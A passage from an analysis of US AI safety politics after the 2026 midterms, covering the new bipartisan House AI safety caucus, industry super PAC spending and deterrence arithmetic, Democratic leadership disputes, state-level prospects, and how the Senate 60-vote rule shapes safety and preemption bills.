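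On 19 November members of both parties formed the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to endorse and develop safety bills, brief members after serious AI incidents and help members outside the relevant committees take part, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026). Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Seven of the other 26 founding members are Republicans, which The Record's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) called notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Three of those seven are from Utah, where the White House stopped Doug Fiefia's safety bill in February.

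The size of the caucus matters too, because a group with a limited budget can intimidate only so many officials. In the theory's hypothetical example, five $10 million campaigns could deter officials as long as no more than 62 of them backed a rule. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would pay for two such campaigns. With every other number unchanged, an official's chance of becoming a target would fall below the 8 percent needed to deter them once 26 members were involved, and the caucus began with 29.

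The example is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size, since the network can raise more money before 2028. Joining a caucus is also a much smaller commitment than sponsoring a bill with mandatory audits. The caucus promises "targeted" guardrails that protect innovation, which few in the industry would oppose. Leading the Future supported two of the founding members, Jay Obernolte and Ritchie Torres. They may have joined because the industry's support doesn't constrain them, or because they want a say in what the caucus endorses.

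Democrats' first disputes over AI are about who will be in charge of it. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader against Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't said what he thinks of that proposal. Disputes like these can delay a bill for months, even without pressure from lobbyists.

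State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Governors of both parties had vetoed or weakened many of the strictest state bills, so new governors could make a large difference. The industry's state-level spending, especially Meta's, could also matter more there than anything Leading the Future does in Washington.

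### Sixty votes

After the election, Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future reminded supporters of regulation that it "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That is true except for measures that can go into a budget bill. Democrats will have 56 senators, so any other safety bill would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. Trump could then veto it. If everyone voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 House members, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

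Trump is unlikely to sign a safety bill without preemption. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax", and after meeting industry executives he said they should police themselves. According to Common Dreams, Public Citizen calculated that those executives had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects connected with him. That is about four times what Leading the Future spent on the midterms. Trump may hold these views without the money, and he can't run again, so the industry can't threaten to oppose his reelection. But if the donations influenced him at all, they were a much better investment than the campaign against Bores.

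The Senate's 60-vote rule makes the remaining threat cheaper to use. To block a bill it dislikes, Leading the Future needs to keep only 41 of the 44 Republican senators from voting for it. Most would oppose it anyway out of loyalty to the president or doubts about regulation, leaving only a handful of plausible supporters. Republican senators from safe states worry mainly about their primaries, where outside money works best, and $20 million is enough to make several of them hesitate. Public First's conservative project and the Alliance for a Better Future could offset that pressure, but neither has yet had to defend a Republican senator from an industry attack in a primary.

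The same rule lets Democrats block preemption. The industry can't get a bill overriding state laws passed without at least 16 Democratic votes, even if all 44 Republicans support it. Any federal law will have to offer something to both sides, as the FRONTIER Act tried to do. If the two sides can't agree, state laws stay in force and Congress passes no safety rules.

Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 elections, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates who take the industry's support. Carson expects AI safety to be a litmus test for politicians of both parties by then. The 2028 primaries will be the first in which members of the new Congress have to defend their votes on AI with all of these groups already operating.
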